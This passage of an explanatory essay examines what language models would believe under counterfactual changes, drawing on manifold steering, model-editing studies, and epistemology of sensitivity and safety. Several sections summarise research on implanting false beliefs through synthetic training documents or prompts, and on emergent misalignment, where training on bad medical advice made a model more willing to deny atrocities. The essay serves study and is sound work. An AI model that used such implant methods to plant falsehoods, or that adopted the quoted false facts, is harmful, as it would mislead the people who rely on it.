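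The mean and the spread don't have separate directions that can simply be added together. Sarfati and colleagues tried to predict the activations for new combinations by adding the effect of changing the mean to the effect of changing the spread, but the predictions didn't match the real activations. Changing a bell curve's mean without changing its spread is a clearly defined change, but no single vector produces it everywhere.

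It is tempting to conclude that the curved edit is right and the straight one wrong. That depends on how the mean came to be 500. If the numbers had centred on 500 from the start, the spread should be 100. But suppose the model had read 1,000 numbers centred on 300 and then 1,000 centred on 700. An ideal observer who assumed that a single bell curve produced them all would estimate a mean of 500 and a spread of

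√(100² + 400² × 0.25) ≈ 224.

A wide forecast centred on 500 can also be a reasonable belief. Sarfati and colleagues ran a prompt with this kind of switch, and the model's forecast widened afterwards. Its mean settled near 700 much faster than the ideal observer's would, while its spread took about 300 tokens to return to normal. They did not test whether the straight-line edit produces the same internal state as the switch, but a wider spread alone does not show that an edit has gone wrong.

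### From Monday to Thursday

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the layer 28 activations of Llama 3.1 8B over all questions with the same answer. The seven averages form a loop in the order of the week, and they used a smooth closed curve through these averages as the activation manifold. The model's answers also form a loop, because the model gives most of the probability to the correct day and most of the rest to the days on either side.

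They then moved the activation from one day's average to another's in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the curve. On the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. On the straight line, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle, unrelated words became more likely than any of the possible answers in some tasks.

To score a path, Wurgaft and colleagues compared the answer probabilities p at each step with the closest point q on a curve fitted to the model's natural answers. Their measure is the Bhattacharyya distance,

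d(p, q) = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ),

which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If p gives Tuesday all the probability and q gives it half, the distance is about 0.35. A path's score accumulates these distances, so a low score means that the answers stayed close to natural ones. On weekdays, the curve scored 0.34 and the straight line 0.93. They repeated the test with months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages, and on average the curve's score was 2.8 times lower.

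The relationship also held in the other direction. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path through natural answers and searched for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the activation path they found matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line.

However, the two edits also differed in how much of the activation they replaced. The curved edit changed only 64 dimensions and kept the rest from the original prompt, while the straight edit replaced all 4,096. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) ran the same four tasks on the instruction-tuned version of the model and confined both edits to 64 dimensions. In the table, the first two columns of scores come from Wurgaft and colleagues and the last two from Oozeer and colleagues. The two studies use different scales, so only scores from the same study are comparable.

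| Task | Straight, all dimensions | Curved, 64 dimensions | Straight, 64 dimensions | Curved, 64 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.1014 | 0.1011 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.1116 | 0.1152 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.0261 | 0.0232 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.1882 | 0.2076 |

The curve's advantage almost disappears. The weekday result is weaker evidence against the curve than it looks, because neither edit worked well on weekdays. The model's top answer was a weekday at no more than 5% of the steps. Letters give a fairer comparison, since the top answer was a letter at about 80% of the steps with both edits. The curve's score was 11% lower for letters, compared with 65% lower in the original study, so some of the original advantage probably came from leaving most of the activation unchanged.

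"Halfway from Monday to Thursday" could mean a belief that the answer is Tuesday or Wednesday. It could equally mean uncertainty between Monday and Thursday, which a person would have after hearing that the answer is one or the other. The scoring treats this uncertainty as unnatural because questions of this kind never produce it, but it is coherent.

### Similarity, backtracking or both?

Following a manifold is a way of ordering alternatives by similarity. Wurgaft and colleagues describe all their edits as shortest paths under different measures of length. The length of a path π is

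∫ √(π̇ᵀ G(π) π̇) dt,

where π̇ is the direction and speed of travel and G says how much a small step in each direction costs. If G is the same everywhere, the shortest path is straight. This is true of Euclidean distance and also of Mahalanobis distance, the measure that moved the museum's café along with the museum. To get a curved path, G has to vary from place to place. One option makes steps expensive wherever natural activations are rare, so the shortest path follows the manifold.

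A second option counts a step as long only if it changes the model's output. Oozeer and colleagues used a measure of this kind on the full activation and got a score of 0.0085 for weekdays, far better than either edit in 64 dimensions. It also did better for months, but worse for letters and ages. They defend the principle because two activations with the same output are behaviourally equivalent. For beliefs, that is true only if "output" includes every later answer. A measure based on the next token alone would miss a change between two beliefs that differ only in their effect on later answers.

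Manifold edits are not quite backtracking, because the prompt stays the same and the earlier tokens keep their original activations. Some points on the curve also match no prompt in the task, since no question about weekdays has an answer between Tuesday and Wednesday. Oozeer and colleagues don't claim a true smooth manifold exists, because their weekday data come from only 49 distinct questions, each in 21 wordings. The curve is a useful approximation to a cluster of points.

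An edit along the curved manifold can still stand in for backtracking when natural prompts show what the target state should look like. For example, researchers can check that an edit to a mean of 500 produces nearly the same forecast as prompts whose numbers have that mean. The edit uses intervention to aim for the kind of state backtracking would produce, while leaving the original list of numbers in place, which the prompts can't do. It also shares a problem with the similarity approach, because the manifold depends on which prompts researchers used to fit it.

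### Changing one fact among many

Nobody has a curve for beliefs about the Eiffel Tower. These beliefs are connected by logic ("if it is in Rome, it is in Italy") and by evidence ("if it is in Rome, its staff probably speak Italian"). The closest research is on model editing, which usually changes a network's weights so that it gives a new answer to a question. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that this is a version of belief revision, the old philosophical problem of how to change one's beliefs in response to new information. Under a classic theory from 1985, one should give up the beliefs that explain and inform the least, but philosophers have not agreed on a standard for choosing them.

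One difficulty Hase and colleagues describe is the problem of many possible worlds. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they might both be American, both Canadian, or both from some third country, so it is unclear what probability the model should give to Obama's being American. Hase and colleagues suggest Lewis's similarity analysis as one way to choose, but say it is often unclear which world is more similar to ours. Simple edits raise the same problem. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, they might live in many other places, with little reason to prefer one. If the Moon were made of cheese, it is unclear whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and called it rock.

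Context could narrow the options, but a typical edit gives the model only a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in London", with no source or evidence. Someone who read this in a newspaper might conclude that somebody had moved the tower, but would conclude nothing about Seattle if they read it in a novel.

The wording of the antecedent can also leave unclear which other beliefs should change. If a network *came to believe* that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome, it would presumably still believe that the tower used to be in Paris, and therefore that somebody had moved it. If it had *always* believed that the tower was in Rome, it would have no reason to think anyone had moved it. A researcher who asks what would have happened "had the network believed it" should say which they mean.

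Hase and colleagues also built an artificial world in which the right answer is known. They generated sentences about 100,000 facts, some of which make others more likely. Where someone studied, for example, affects what they probably do for a living. They trained a small language model on the sentences and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. If S is a place of study and J a job, the Bayesian model calculates

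P(J) = Σ P(J | S) P(S),

adding over all the places where the person might have studied. Suppose an edit makes it 95% likely that someone studied at a university where 60% of graduates go into politics, and 5% likely that they studied at one where 10% do. The probability that they are a politician should then be 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.575.

After editing, the language model always gave the new answer to the edited question. But when a linked answer should also have changed, it got that answer right only 1% of the time. For example, changing a person's university should have changed their most likely job from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model didn't make that change. It didn't even accept the sentence saying that the edited fact "is true". The model was very small, with 83 million parameters, and it had not learned what words like "not" and "or" mean before the edits. Hase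 and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

### How far edits spread in larger models

RippleEdits is a benchmark of about 5,000 edits that tests whether each edit changes the related facts it should and leaves the others the same. According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), methods that edit a model's weights originally changed fewer than half of the related facts that should have changed. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better.

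Newer editing methods have not solved the problem. *SUIT* (2025) tested two of them and the older MEMIT on 100 edits about well-known people and things. Models edited with the newer methods drew the logical consequences in only 21% and 26% of cases, compared with 19% for MEMIT. All three methods scored zero on questions that refer to the edited fact indirectly, such as where the most famous work of Gustave Eiffel's company stands. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports somewhat better results for two models that generate text by filling in blanks rather than writing from left to right. These models drew the logical consequences of successful edits in 33% and 50% of cases.

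Edits can also change facts that should stay the same. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five editing methods on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did, but so did 64.7% of the facts that the model had known and should have kept. At these rates, an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome would be about as likely to change the model's belief about the tower's height as its belief about the tower's country.

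Huang and colleagues then developed a method for planning the wanted and unwanted changes together. After editing with this method, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters drew 72.1% of the logical consequences, compared with 63.1% for the best rival method. These scores are weaker evidence of how beliefs spread by themselves, because they gave every method a list of neighbouring facts to edit directly.

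Huang and colleagues found that, with most methods, edits more often produced the wanted changes when training had already tied the facts together in the model's parameters. Unwanted changes were more common when the facts to be kept had closely packed representations. They point out that these are correlations. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) likewise describes edits that reach apparently unrelated facts because the model represents them in similar ways. But similar representations are not a reason why those facts ought to change.

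Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested more distant consequences of false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. A surgical edit to the weights mostly did not change such answers, even though the researchers had edited in every clause of a long description of the false fact. A persuasive prompt and further training on documents that assumed the fact both did.

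The prompt, a form of backtracking, extended the change to distant consequences. But when Slocum and colleagues told the model to answer according to what it really believed, it often went back to the truth. It seems to have treated the false fact partly as something the prompt had claimed, so researchers might not be able to infer from its behavior what it would do if it believed the fact outright.

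If gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, a year on Earth might have a different length, or something else might keep it the same. Slocum and colleagues specified which possible world they meant by writing several paragraphs about each false fact, including its background and implications, so the model did not have to guess. This works well, but it means that the researchers chose the closeness ordering themselves.

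### When the links are only habits of text

A defender of natural states can argue that the network already has its own ordering. If its belief about the café usually follows its belief about the museum, an edit should preserve that link. But the link may only reflect how people write. For example, the edit that moved the Louvre to Rome may have also given it a papal founder only because texts about Rome often mention popes. The network would then be associating two topics without any reason to believe that one fact supports the other.

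The objection has some force. Hofweber and colleagues point out that the most efficient way to learn a body of text might be to form a simplified and inaccurate picture of the world. Sarfati and colleagues noticed a possible example. After 100 numbers, the model forecasts a bell curve even though the list still doesn't look much like one. They infer that the model expects numbers to be normally distributed before it has the evidence. An edit that preserves the bell shape also preserves this expectation, justified or not.

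But some links come from the prompt rather than from training. In another experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues, the prompt was a long list of ordinary words such as "film" and "rain". Each word had an arbitrary place on a five-by-five grid, and the list followed a random walk between neighbouring squares. The model's activations came to reflect the grid, although ordinary writing doesn't arrange these words that way. Moving along the fitted surface changed the model's horizontal position on the grid but barely changed its vertical position. The prompt contained evidence for the links between these states, so it was reasonable for the model to rely on them.

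Researchers also can't easily tell from outside whether a link is unreasonable. Hase and colleagues emphasise that two rational people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence if their background beliefs differ. A network that believes all museum cafés share the museum's hours is right to change both beliefs together, even if it is mistaken about cafés in general. Researchers would have to check the network's background beliefs before calling the link a habit.

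Researchers can check whether the network treats the museum's opening as evidence about the café by adding to the prompt that this café has its own entrance and keeps its own hours. If it does, its belief about the café should stop following its belief about the museum. If the two beliefs still change together, the link is probably just an association. Researchers could then fit the covariance, or the manifold, on prompts that include this information and see whether the edit still changes both beliefs.

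A prediction of what the network would do after reading that the museum is open should include even the links that fail this test, because the network would still have them. We need to separate the links that pass from those that fail only if we claim that the network would have responded *rationally*.

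## If the fact had been different, would the network have believed differently?

A network could revise its beliefs about the museum and the café perfectly rationally and still not know whether the museum is open. For example, it might rely on an old web page that happens to be right today. A lucky belief can affect answers and fit with other beliefs just as knowledge would, so to tell them apart we have to examine how the belief depends on the fact.

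### Sensitivity, adherence and safety

In 1981 the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed two counterfactual conditions for knowledge. Suppose someone has a true belief that p and formed it by a method M. They know p only if the belief meets both conditions:

- *Sensitivity:* if p were false and they used M to decide whether p, they would not believe p.
- *Adherence:* if p were true and they used M to decide whether p, they would believe p.

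Nozick mentioned the method to handle cases like a grandmother who sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he had been ill, the family would have kept him away and told her he was fine, and she would have believed them. But she would then have been relying on their word, which is a different method from looking at him. If he had been ill and she had looked at him, she would have noticed.

In 1999 Ernest Sosa proposed a condition that runs in the other direction:

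- *Safety:* if they were to believe p, p would be true.

This is not equivalent to sensitivity, although it looks like a restatement of it, because a counterfactual does not imply its contrapositive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* gives an example from Lewis. It may be true that if Boris had gone to the party, Olga would still have gone. It does not follow that if Olga had not gone, Boris would not have gone, because he may have stayed at home only to avoid her.

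On Lewis's analysis, every true belief would be safe, because the closest world where someone holds a belief they actually hold is the actual world. Sosa therefore meant something stronger, that a safe belief is true in all nearby worlds where the person holds it. Nozick also rejected Lewis's treatment of antecedents that are already true, so his adherence condition covers a range of nearby worlds.

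| Condition | Worlds that matter | What must be true in them |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | The nearest worlds where p is false, however far away | The person does not believe p |
| Adherence | Nearby worlds where p is true | The person believes p |
| Safety | All nearby worlds where the person believes p | p is true |

A belief can be sensitive without being safe. In a case from Alvin Goldman, Mary's unreliable thermometer happens to show her true temperature, 38°C. In the nearest world where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief, so her belief is sensitive. In another nearby world, she reads the thermometer and forms a false belief, so her belief is not safe.

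Conversely, a belief can be safe even if the network would have held it whatever the facts were. Suppose a network treats every statement as true, including "gold is denser than water". Gold does not float in any nearby world, so that belief is safe. Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard deal with such cases by also requiring that the same method could not easily produce a false belief about something else. The network fails that test because it also believes that gold is lighter than water.

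Each condition faces a well-known kind of counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Saul Kripke's counterexample to sensitivity. Henry is in a county full of fake barns and happens to look at a real one. All the fakes are green and all the real barns are red, but Henry does not know this. If there had been no barn there, he might have seen a fake and still believed that there was a barn. But he would not have believed that there was a *red* barn. Sensitivity therefore allows him to know that there is a red barn but not that there is a barn, which seems absurd.

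For adherence, consider someone who sees a car coming down the road but could easily have been watching a squirrel instead. They know that a car is coming, even though in a nearby world where it is also coming they have no belief about it. (This counts against adherence only if keeping an eye on the road is still their method while they watch the squirrel.)

Juan Comesaña proposed a counterexample to safety. Judy gives guests correct directions to a Halloween party, but the host will move the party if Judy sees Michael. One guest nearly came in a realistic Michael costume. He seems to know where the party is, but he could easily have ended up with a false belief. Defenders of safety can reply that the world where he wears the costume is not near in the relevant way, but they then have to explain what makes a world near.

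Most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a requirement for knowledge, partly because it would allow someone to know that they have hands but not that they aren't a handless victim of a deceiving demon. Researchers can still use sensitivity to study networks, because finding out whether a belief depends on a fact is informative even if some knowledge doesn't require that dependence.

They then have to decide what counts as a network's method of forming beliefs. *Sensitivity theory and the individuation of belief-formation methods* argues that sensitivity needs narrowly defined methods and adherence needs broad ones. Suppose we count reading an accurate report and reading a mistaken one as different methods. A network that copies whatever it reads then passes the sensitivity test, because mistaken reports no longer count. But excluding those reports also stops the adherence test from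 catching a network that would give up a true belief after reading one.

### Can the past be different too?

Which worlds count as the nearest where p is false depends on whether the past may differ, and this matters most for beliefs that rest on induction. In Sosa's example, Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down the chute of his apartment building and later believes it is in the basement. If we keep the past as it was, the bag could have failed to arrive only by getting stuck on the way down. Ernie would still have believed it was in the basement, so his belief is not sensitive, although he seems to know where the bag is.

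Kevin Wallbridge defends a backtracking reading in *Sensitivity, Induction, and Miracles* (2018). Bags hardly ever get stuck, so if this one had not been in the basement, Ernie would probably not have dropped it. Then he would not have believed it was there, so his belief is sensitive after all.

Critics answer that even with backtracking, some inductive beliefs count as sensitive while others that seem just as good do not. Someone who has seen hundreds of black ravens believes that the next one is black. If it had been white, it would have been a rare albino and the others would still have been black, so the person would still have believed it was black, even if we let the past differ. Now suppose a lazy examiner rolls a die and gives the whole class the same mark. A student who infers her mark from her classmates' marks has a sensitive belief on either reading. It is hard to accept that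 she knows her mark while the person watching ravens does not know that the next one is black.

The same problem arises whenever someone asks a language model about the present. Suppose a model's training data end in June, and in December it believes that a minister is in office. If the minister had resigned in November, the model would still believe this. If the minister had never taken office, the training documents would have been different, and the belief probably would have been too. The first case matters to someone who wants to rely on the model for current news, and the second to someone who wants to know whether the belief came from evidence at all.

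Safety allows more differences in the past. Suppose Sally sees red shoes in a showroom with red lighting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a world where the owner had earlier put white shoes on display instead as close. In that world, Sally would falsely believe that the shoes were red, so her actual belief is not safe.

### What has to change in a network

For a network, the link from fact to belief has several steps:

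fact → texts → training → weights → activation.

If the fact appears in the prompt, the link is shorter:

fact → prompt → activation.

Editing the activation cuts it off from the causes that normally determine it. Researchers can use the same edit to make the network represent Melbourne as Australia's capital, whatever the capital is and whatever the training documents contained. The edit therefore removes the dependence of belief on fact that the sensitivity question is about.

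The test therefore has to start further back. This resembles backtracking, but when researchers searched for a prompt that would flip the probe, the flip was the antecedent. Here the antecedent is a change in the fact, and researchers check whether the probe flips as a result.

When the prompt states a fact, researchers can write the prompt that would have existed if the fact had been different. For example, if the museum had opened on Mondays, its website would have listed different hours, and a user who pasted the page into the prompt would have pasted those hours. The researchers don't change the weights, the rest of the prompt, or the statement they apply the probe to, such as "the museum is open today".

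Changing a fact in the prompt works best when the network has no other information about it. If a prompt states that Melbourne is Australia's capital, the network's weights still contain what it learned about Canberra. In Chalmers's terms, the prompt may change the network's occurrent belief, the one active now, without changing its dispositional one.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, measured how often an ordinary model adopts a false fact from its prompt as its own. They put false facts in a marked part of Qwen3-8B's prompt and counted a response only if it relied on the fact without naming the prompt as the source. The original model did this 9% of the time on simple questions about the fact. When its responses relied on a fact, they almost always named the prompt as the source.

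They then trained the model on documents about thousands of false facts, putting the fact each document assumed before it. They wanted a single model that would believe any fact in the marked part of its prompt. On facts not used in this training, the rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after 10,000.

To test whether the model was only pretending to believe the false facts, Sutradhar and Roger translated its middle-layer activations into words and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. In the original model, these words appeared much more strongly when the prompt contained a false fact than when it did not. In the trained model, they appeared about as strongly for a false fact as for a true one. But the belief was weaker than one produced by training on documents about that fact alone, in that the model gave it up more often when users challenged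 it.

Invented facts that contradict nothing the network learned in training, such as the opening hours of a museum that does not exist, are therefore a fairer test of whether its beliefs follow the prompt.

### Changing what the network learned

A fact stored in the weights came from the training data, so the change has to start there. Ideally, researchers would rewrite every document as it would have been if the fact had been different, then retrain the network from scratch. That would be extremely expensive for a large model. Each cheaper method either leaves in place something that would have been different or changes something that would have stayed the same.

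| Method | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain without some documents | Statements of the fact disappear | All other documents |
| Retrain with altered documents | Those documents state the opposite | All other documents |
| Influence estimate | A calculated small shift in the weights | All other documents, and the way the weights respond to them |
| Further training on synthetic documents | New documents come after the old ones | Everything the network has already read |
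| Compare models with different cut-offs | The world's real texts over some period | Possibly very little |

Removing every document about a fact shows what the network would have believed if nobody had written about it. A network that never reads which city is Australia's capital might have no view, or might guess Sydney because it is the largest city. But if the capital had been Melbourne, people would have written about that, so researchers testing this case alter the documents instead of removing them. They also have to find and change indirect evidence, such as the addresses of embassies, or the network may still work out that the capital is Canberra.

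Researchers should also reuse the random starting weights and the order of documents, so that a belief does not change by chance.

An influence estimate replaces retraining with a calculation. Suppose training has found weights θ that minimise the average loss L over n documents, where the loss measures how badly the network predicts each document. If researchers replace document z with an altered version z̃, the weights should shift by approximately

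Δθ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ (∇L(z) − ∇L(z̃)),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and H describes how steeply the average loss curves around θ. If r is the probe's reading of a statement, the estimated change in the reading is ∇r · Δθ.

The formula assumes that the change is small, which is a problem for well-known facts. Suppose a thousand documents state a fact and ten would be enough for the network to learn it. Replacing any single document changes nothing, so the thousand estimated effects add up to zero. But replacing all thousand documents would change the belief. The network can therefore be sensitive to the fact even when each document has little influence.

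Researchers can compare models trained before and after a fact actually changed. If an election falls between two models' training cut-offs, researchers can check whether the newer model believes that the winner is in office, without guessing what people would have written. However, the newer model may also differ in size and design, and its training documents probably still include years of articles about the previous government. It also learns that the office changed hands, which it would not have learned if the winner had always been in office.

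### Implanting a belief with new documents

Slocum and colleagues used further training to implant the 450°F oven temperature and 23 other false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the fact were true. They also added 40,000 ordinary web documents and put a special marker before each synthetic one, because the model otherwise tended to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.

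The facts came in four kinds. Some were about events after the model's training cut-off, and some were plausible but false claims about earlier events. Others were technical errors that sound right, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The rest contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

Slocum and colleagues tested for belief by training truth probes at layer 35 on general-knowledge questions. They counted a fact as implanted only if the probe classified the false version as true *and* the true version as false. In models given extra training, it usually did, except for the most obviously false facts. Prompts written to be as convincing as possible had the same effect on the probe. But models given these prompts often abandoned the fact when a second model argued against it, while the models with extra training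 usually defended it. A change in the probe's classifications is therefore weak evidence of belief unless the model also defends the fact when challenged.

A stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B used 20 implanted false facts, 20 implanted true ones and 20 facts the model already knew. For each fact, a probe was trained to separate true from false on the other 59 and then tested on that one. The probes could still pick out most of the implanted falsehoods, but they failed for all the facts about events after the cut-off and for three of the five about earlier events. A probe's success does not prove that the model disbelieves the implanted facts, because the probe may have picked up on expressions of surprise, which were more common in the synthetic documents than in ordinary text.

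The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, yet labeled it false when asked to find the errors in a text. The model had already been trained on countless documents based on the correct law, and these still affect its weights, so the result doesn't show that its belief about gravity is insensitive to its training data. If all of those documents had assumed an inverse cube law from the beginning, the network would probably have learned that law just as easily. Further training tests whether a network revises a belief it already has, which can be much harder than forming one for the first time.

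Successful implants can mislead in the opposite direction. Few facts in ordinary training data have 40,000 documents about them, so a network that accepts a false fact after this much repetition might not have learned it from a handful of mentions. The training can also do unrelated damage. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on documents about one false fact lost some of their ability to tell real things from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts. Sutradhar and Roger's own model, which was given its facts in the prompt, kept most of that ability.

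### What a model believes in character

Some changes to a prompt or to training should not change a model's belief about a fact because they provide no evidence about it. For example, Charles Darwin's contemporaries believed that light travels through an invisible ether, but asking a model to play Darwin gives it no reason to think that they were right.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with ten historical figures and five typical people from various periods. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B take on the characters in four ways: a prompt describing the person, up to 32 biographical questions and answers, further training on 300 answers in character, and a longer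 procedure called Open Character Training, which also trains the model to describe itself as the character.

They compared these characters with emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, here bad medical advice, makes it behave badly in general. They scaled the probe's readings so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. The table shows how far each kind of training moved false statements towards 1 in the Llama model, how often the model defended them when challenged, and how often it reasoned from them when answering a later question.

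| Training | Shift in the probe's reading | Defended when challenged | Used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because they use different statements. For the characters, the statements are falsehoods that the character would have believed. For emergent misalignment, the shift column covers statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, while the other two columns cover 13 categories of statement.

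The 300 answers made the model identify itself as the character 98.4% of the time, but they hardly changed the probe's readings. The model often withdrew a false claim while continuing to speak as the character. Its beliefs about the world mostly stayed the same even when its statements changed. The character did have some effect, since readings for falsehoods it would have believed were consistently higher, relative to where they started, than readings for other falsehoods.

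Open Character Training went further and also made the Llama model deny modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than before. But the emergent misalignment results are more worrying for anyone interested in knowledge, because bad medical advice is no evidence about whether an atrocity happened. The model's beliefs changed even though nobody had changed any document about the events.

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it. The challenges provide some independent evidence that the probes track belief. Models trained on in-character answers defended about 7% of statements with probe readings one standard deviation below average and 27% of those with readings one standard deviation above it. The relationship is weak, but it held for 14 of the 15 characters.

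Slocum and colleagues did flip the probe with their prompts, probably because they wrote them to convince the model that a fact was true, whereas a prompt to play Darwin is only an instruction to imitate him. A network that distinguishes evidence from instructions should respond differently to the two kinds of prompt.

### What counts as knowledge in a language model

Researchers often credit a language model with knowing a fact if it correctly fills in the blank in "The capital of Germany is ___". Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, point out that the same model may answer "Hamburg" when the question is worded slightly differently. They adapted five definitions of knowledge from philosophy to language models.

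| Definition | What the model needs besides a true p | How one might check |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | It believes p and everything that follows from p, and nothing that contradicts it | Rephrase the question and ask about consequences |
| Justified belief | It believes p, and we can partly explain why | Trace the answer to training documents, or check its reasoning or citations |
| Knowledge as basic | p is in its store of knowledge | Find a part of the model that holds only known facts |
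| Intellectual virtue | It believes p, and only an aim at truth led it there | Distinguish recall from guessing inside the model |
| Successful prediction | It probably believes p and the relevant consequences of p, and these are true | Ask about closely related facts |

In a survey of 100 philosophers and computer scientists, the two groups preferred different definitions of knowledge. Fierro and colleagues conclude that most work on language models relies loosely on true belief or successful prediction, usually without checking the consequences those definitions require. For example, a model that knows Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami should also know that he lives in Miami.

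None of the five definitions depends on what the model would have believed if p had been false. (Fierro and colleagues credit the justified-belief definition to Nozick, although he is best known for his sensitivity account.) Coherence doesn't establish this either, since a network could hold perfectly consistent beliefs about Messi and keep all of them whatever the documents had contained. Intellectual virtue comes closest because it concerns what caused the belief, but nobody has a reliable test for whether a model aims at truth.

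Tracing an answer to training documents also helps, but it doesn't show whether different documents would have led to a different belief. If a model answers "yes" whenever it is asked whether a city is a capital, researchers might trace its answer about Canberra to articles about Canberra and never notice that it would have said the same about Melbourne.

### Measuring both kinds of dependence

Researchers could measure what these definitions leave out. In an invented example, a network believes 200 true statements, so its accuracy on them is 100%. For 100 of them, researchers rewrite all the source texts to imply the opposite, retrain the network, and find that the probe's reading flips for 60. For the other 100, they change details unrelated to the fact, such as the author's name or the order of the paragraphs, and the reading stays the same for 95.

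The *reversal rate*, which measures how often beliefs follow what the texts state, is therefore 60%. The *stability rate*, which measures how often beliefs stay the same under changes that should not matter, is 95%. Reversal corresponds to sensitivity if the texts would have changed with the fact. Stability is closer to adherence, since the fact stays true while other things vary.

A high score on one of them means little without the other. A network whose beliefs changed at random after any edit could have a high reversal rate, and one whose beliefs never changed would have perfect stability. If we add the two rates and subtract 1, both of these networks score about 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The network in the example scores

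0.60 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.55.

The rates are also uncertain because each group has only 100 statements. The 95% confidence intervals are about 50% to 69% for reversal and 89% to 98% for stability.

The network was right about all 100 statements in the first group, but for 40 of them it would have believed the same thing if the texts had implied the opposite. Accuracy on the actual facts could not have revealed this low reversal rate, because a network with perfect accuracy can have a reversal rate anywhere from 0% to 100%. Measuring the reversal rate requires changing the texts.

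The 40 failures may have different causes. The network might tend to call statements of a certain form true, or it might have inferred the fact from a general pattern, for example that a village has a church because most villages in the region have one. The researchers may also have missed some of the relevant texts, in which case the original belief could be reasonable given the texts they left unchanged. They can separate these causes by also reversing the general pattern and by searching for texts that still support the original belief.

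The role-playing and emergent misalignment results suggest that tests should include irrelevant changes other than changes to authors' names. Beliefs that stay the same when paragraphs are reordered may still shift after the network is trained on bad advice about an unrelated subject.

### When the texts are wrong together

These tests all start from the texts, so they don't test the link between the texts and the fact. If one reference work contains a mistake and hundreds of websites copy it, a network that follows its sources will be wrong too. It may be tracking what people write rather than the fact itself.

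Suppose that for the statements in the invented example, the texts would have been different in only 80% of cases if the facts had been. If the network follows the change in 60% of those cases and keeps its belief in all the others, its beliefs follow the facts in

0.8 × 0.6 = 48%

of cases. Researchers could improve the network until its reversal rate was 100%, and this figure would still be only 80%.

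One reply is that people are in the same position. Most people who know that Canberra is Australia's capital learned it from a book or a teacher and would have believed something else if their source had been wrong. We still say they know it, because in this case the sources depend on the facts. The same could be true of a network, but then its knowledge depends partly on how well people check what they publish, and we can't establish that by examining the network.

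Researchers can at least test how a network chooses between sources that disagree. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models favour either the claim that appears most often or sources that look trustworthy. A network that favours the most frequent claim will accept a much-copied error over a single correct report. Researchers could test for this by training a network on 90 copies of one claim and 10 independent reports of the opposite, then repeating the training with the claims swapped. If the network believes the copied claim both times, its belief depends on the number of documents and not on where they came from.

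A probe can have the same fault. If it detects whether a statement is the kind of thing people usually write, its output will follow changes in the texts perfectly, even if the network represents what is true separately. Testing the probe on statements that many people repeat but the network has good reason to reject would help show which of the two it detects.

Synthetic documents also show that a network's beliefs can be sensitive without being safe. A network that believes whatever its documents imply would have believed differently if the facts, and with them the documents, had been different. But it would also believe any falsehood that somebody could easily have slipped into the documents, so following them more closely makes the safety of its beliefs depend more on the people who write them.

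Some facts, such as sums, do not depend on texts. If a printed report gives the sum of 212 and 199 as 421, a network that can add has a reason to believe 411 instead. We cannot ask what it would have believed if the sum had been different, because no possible world has a different sum. Researchers would have to give it other sums with misprinted answers and count how often it believes the misprint.
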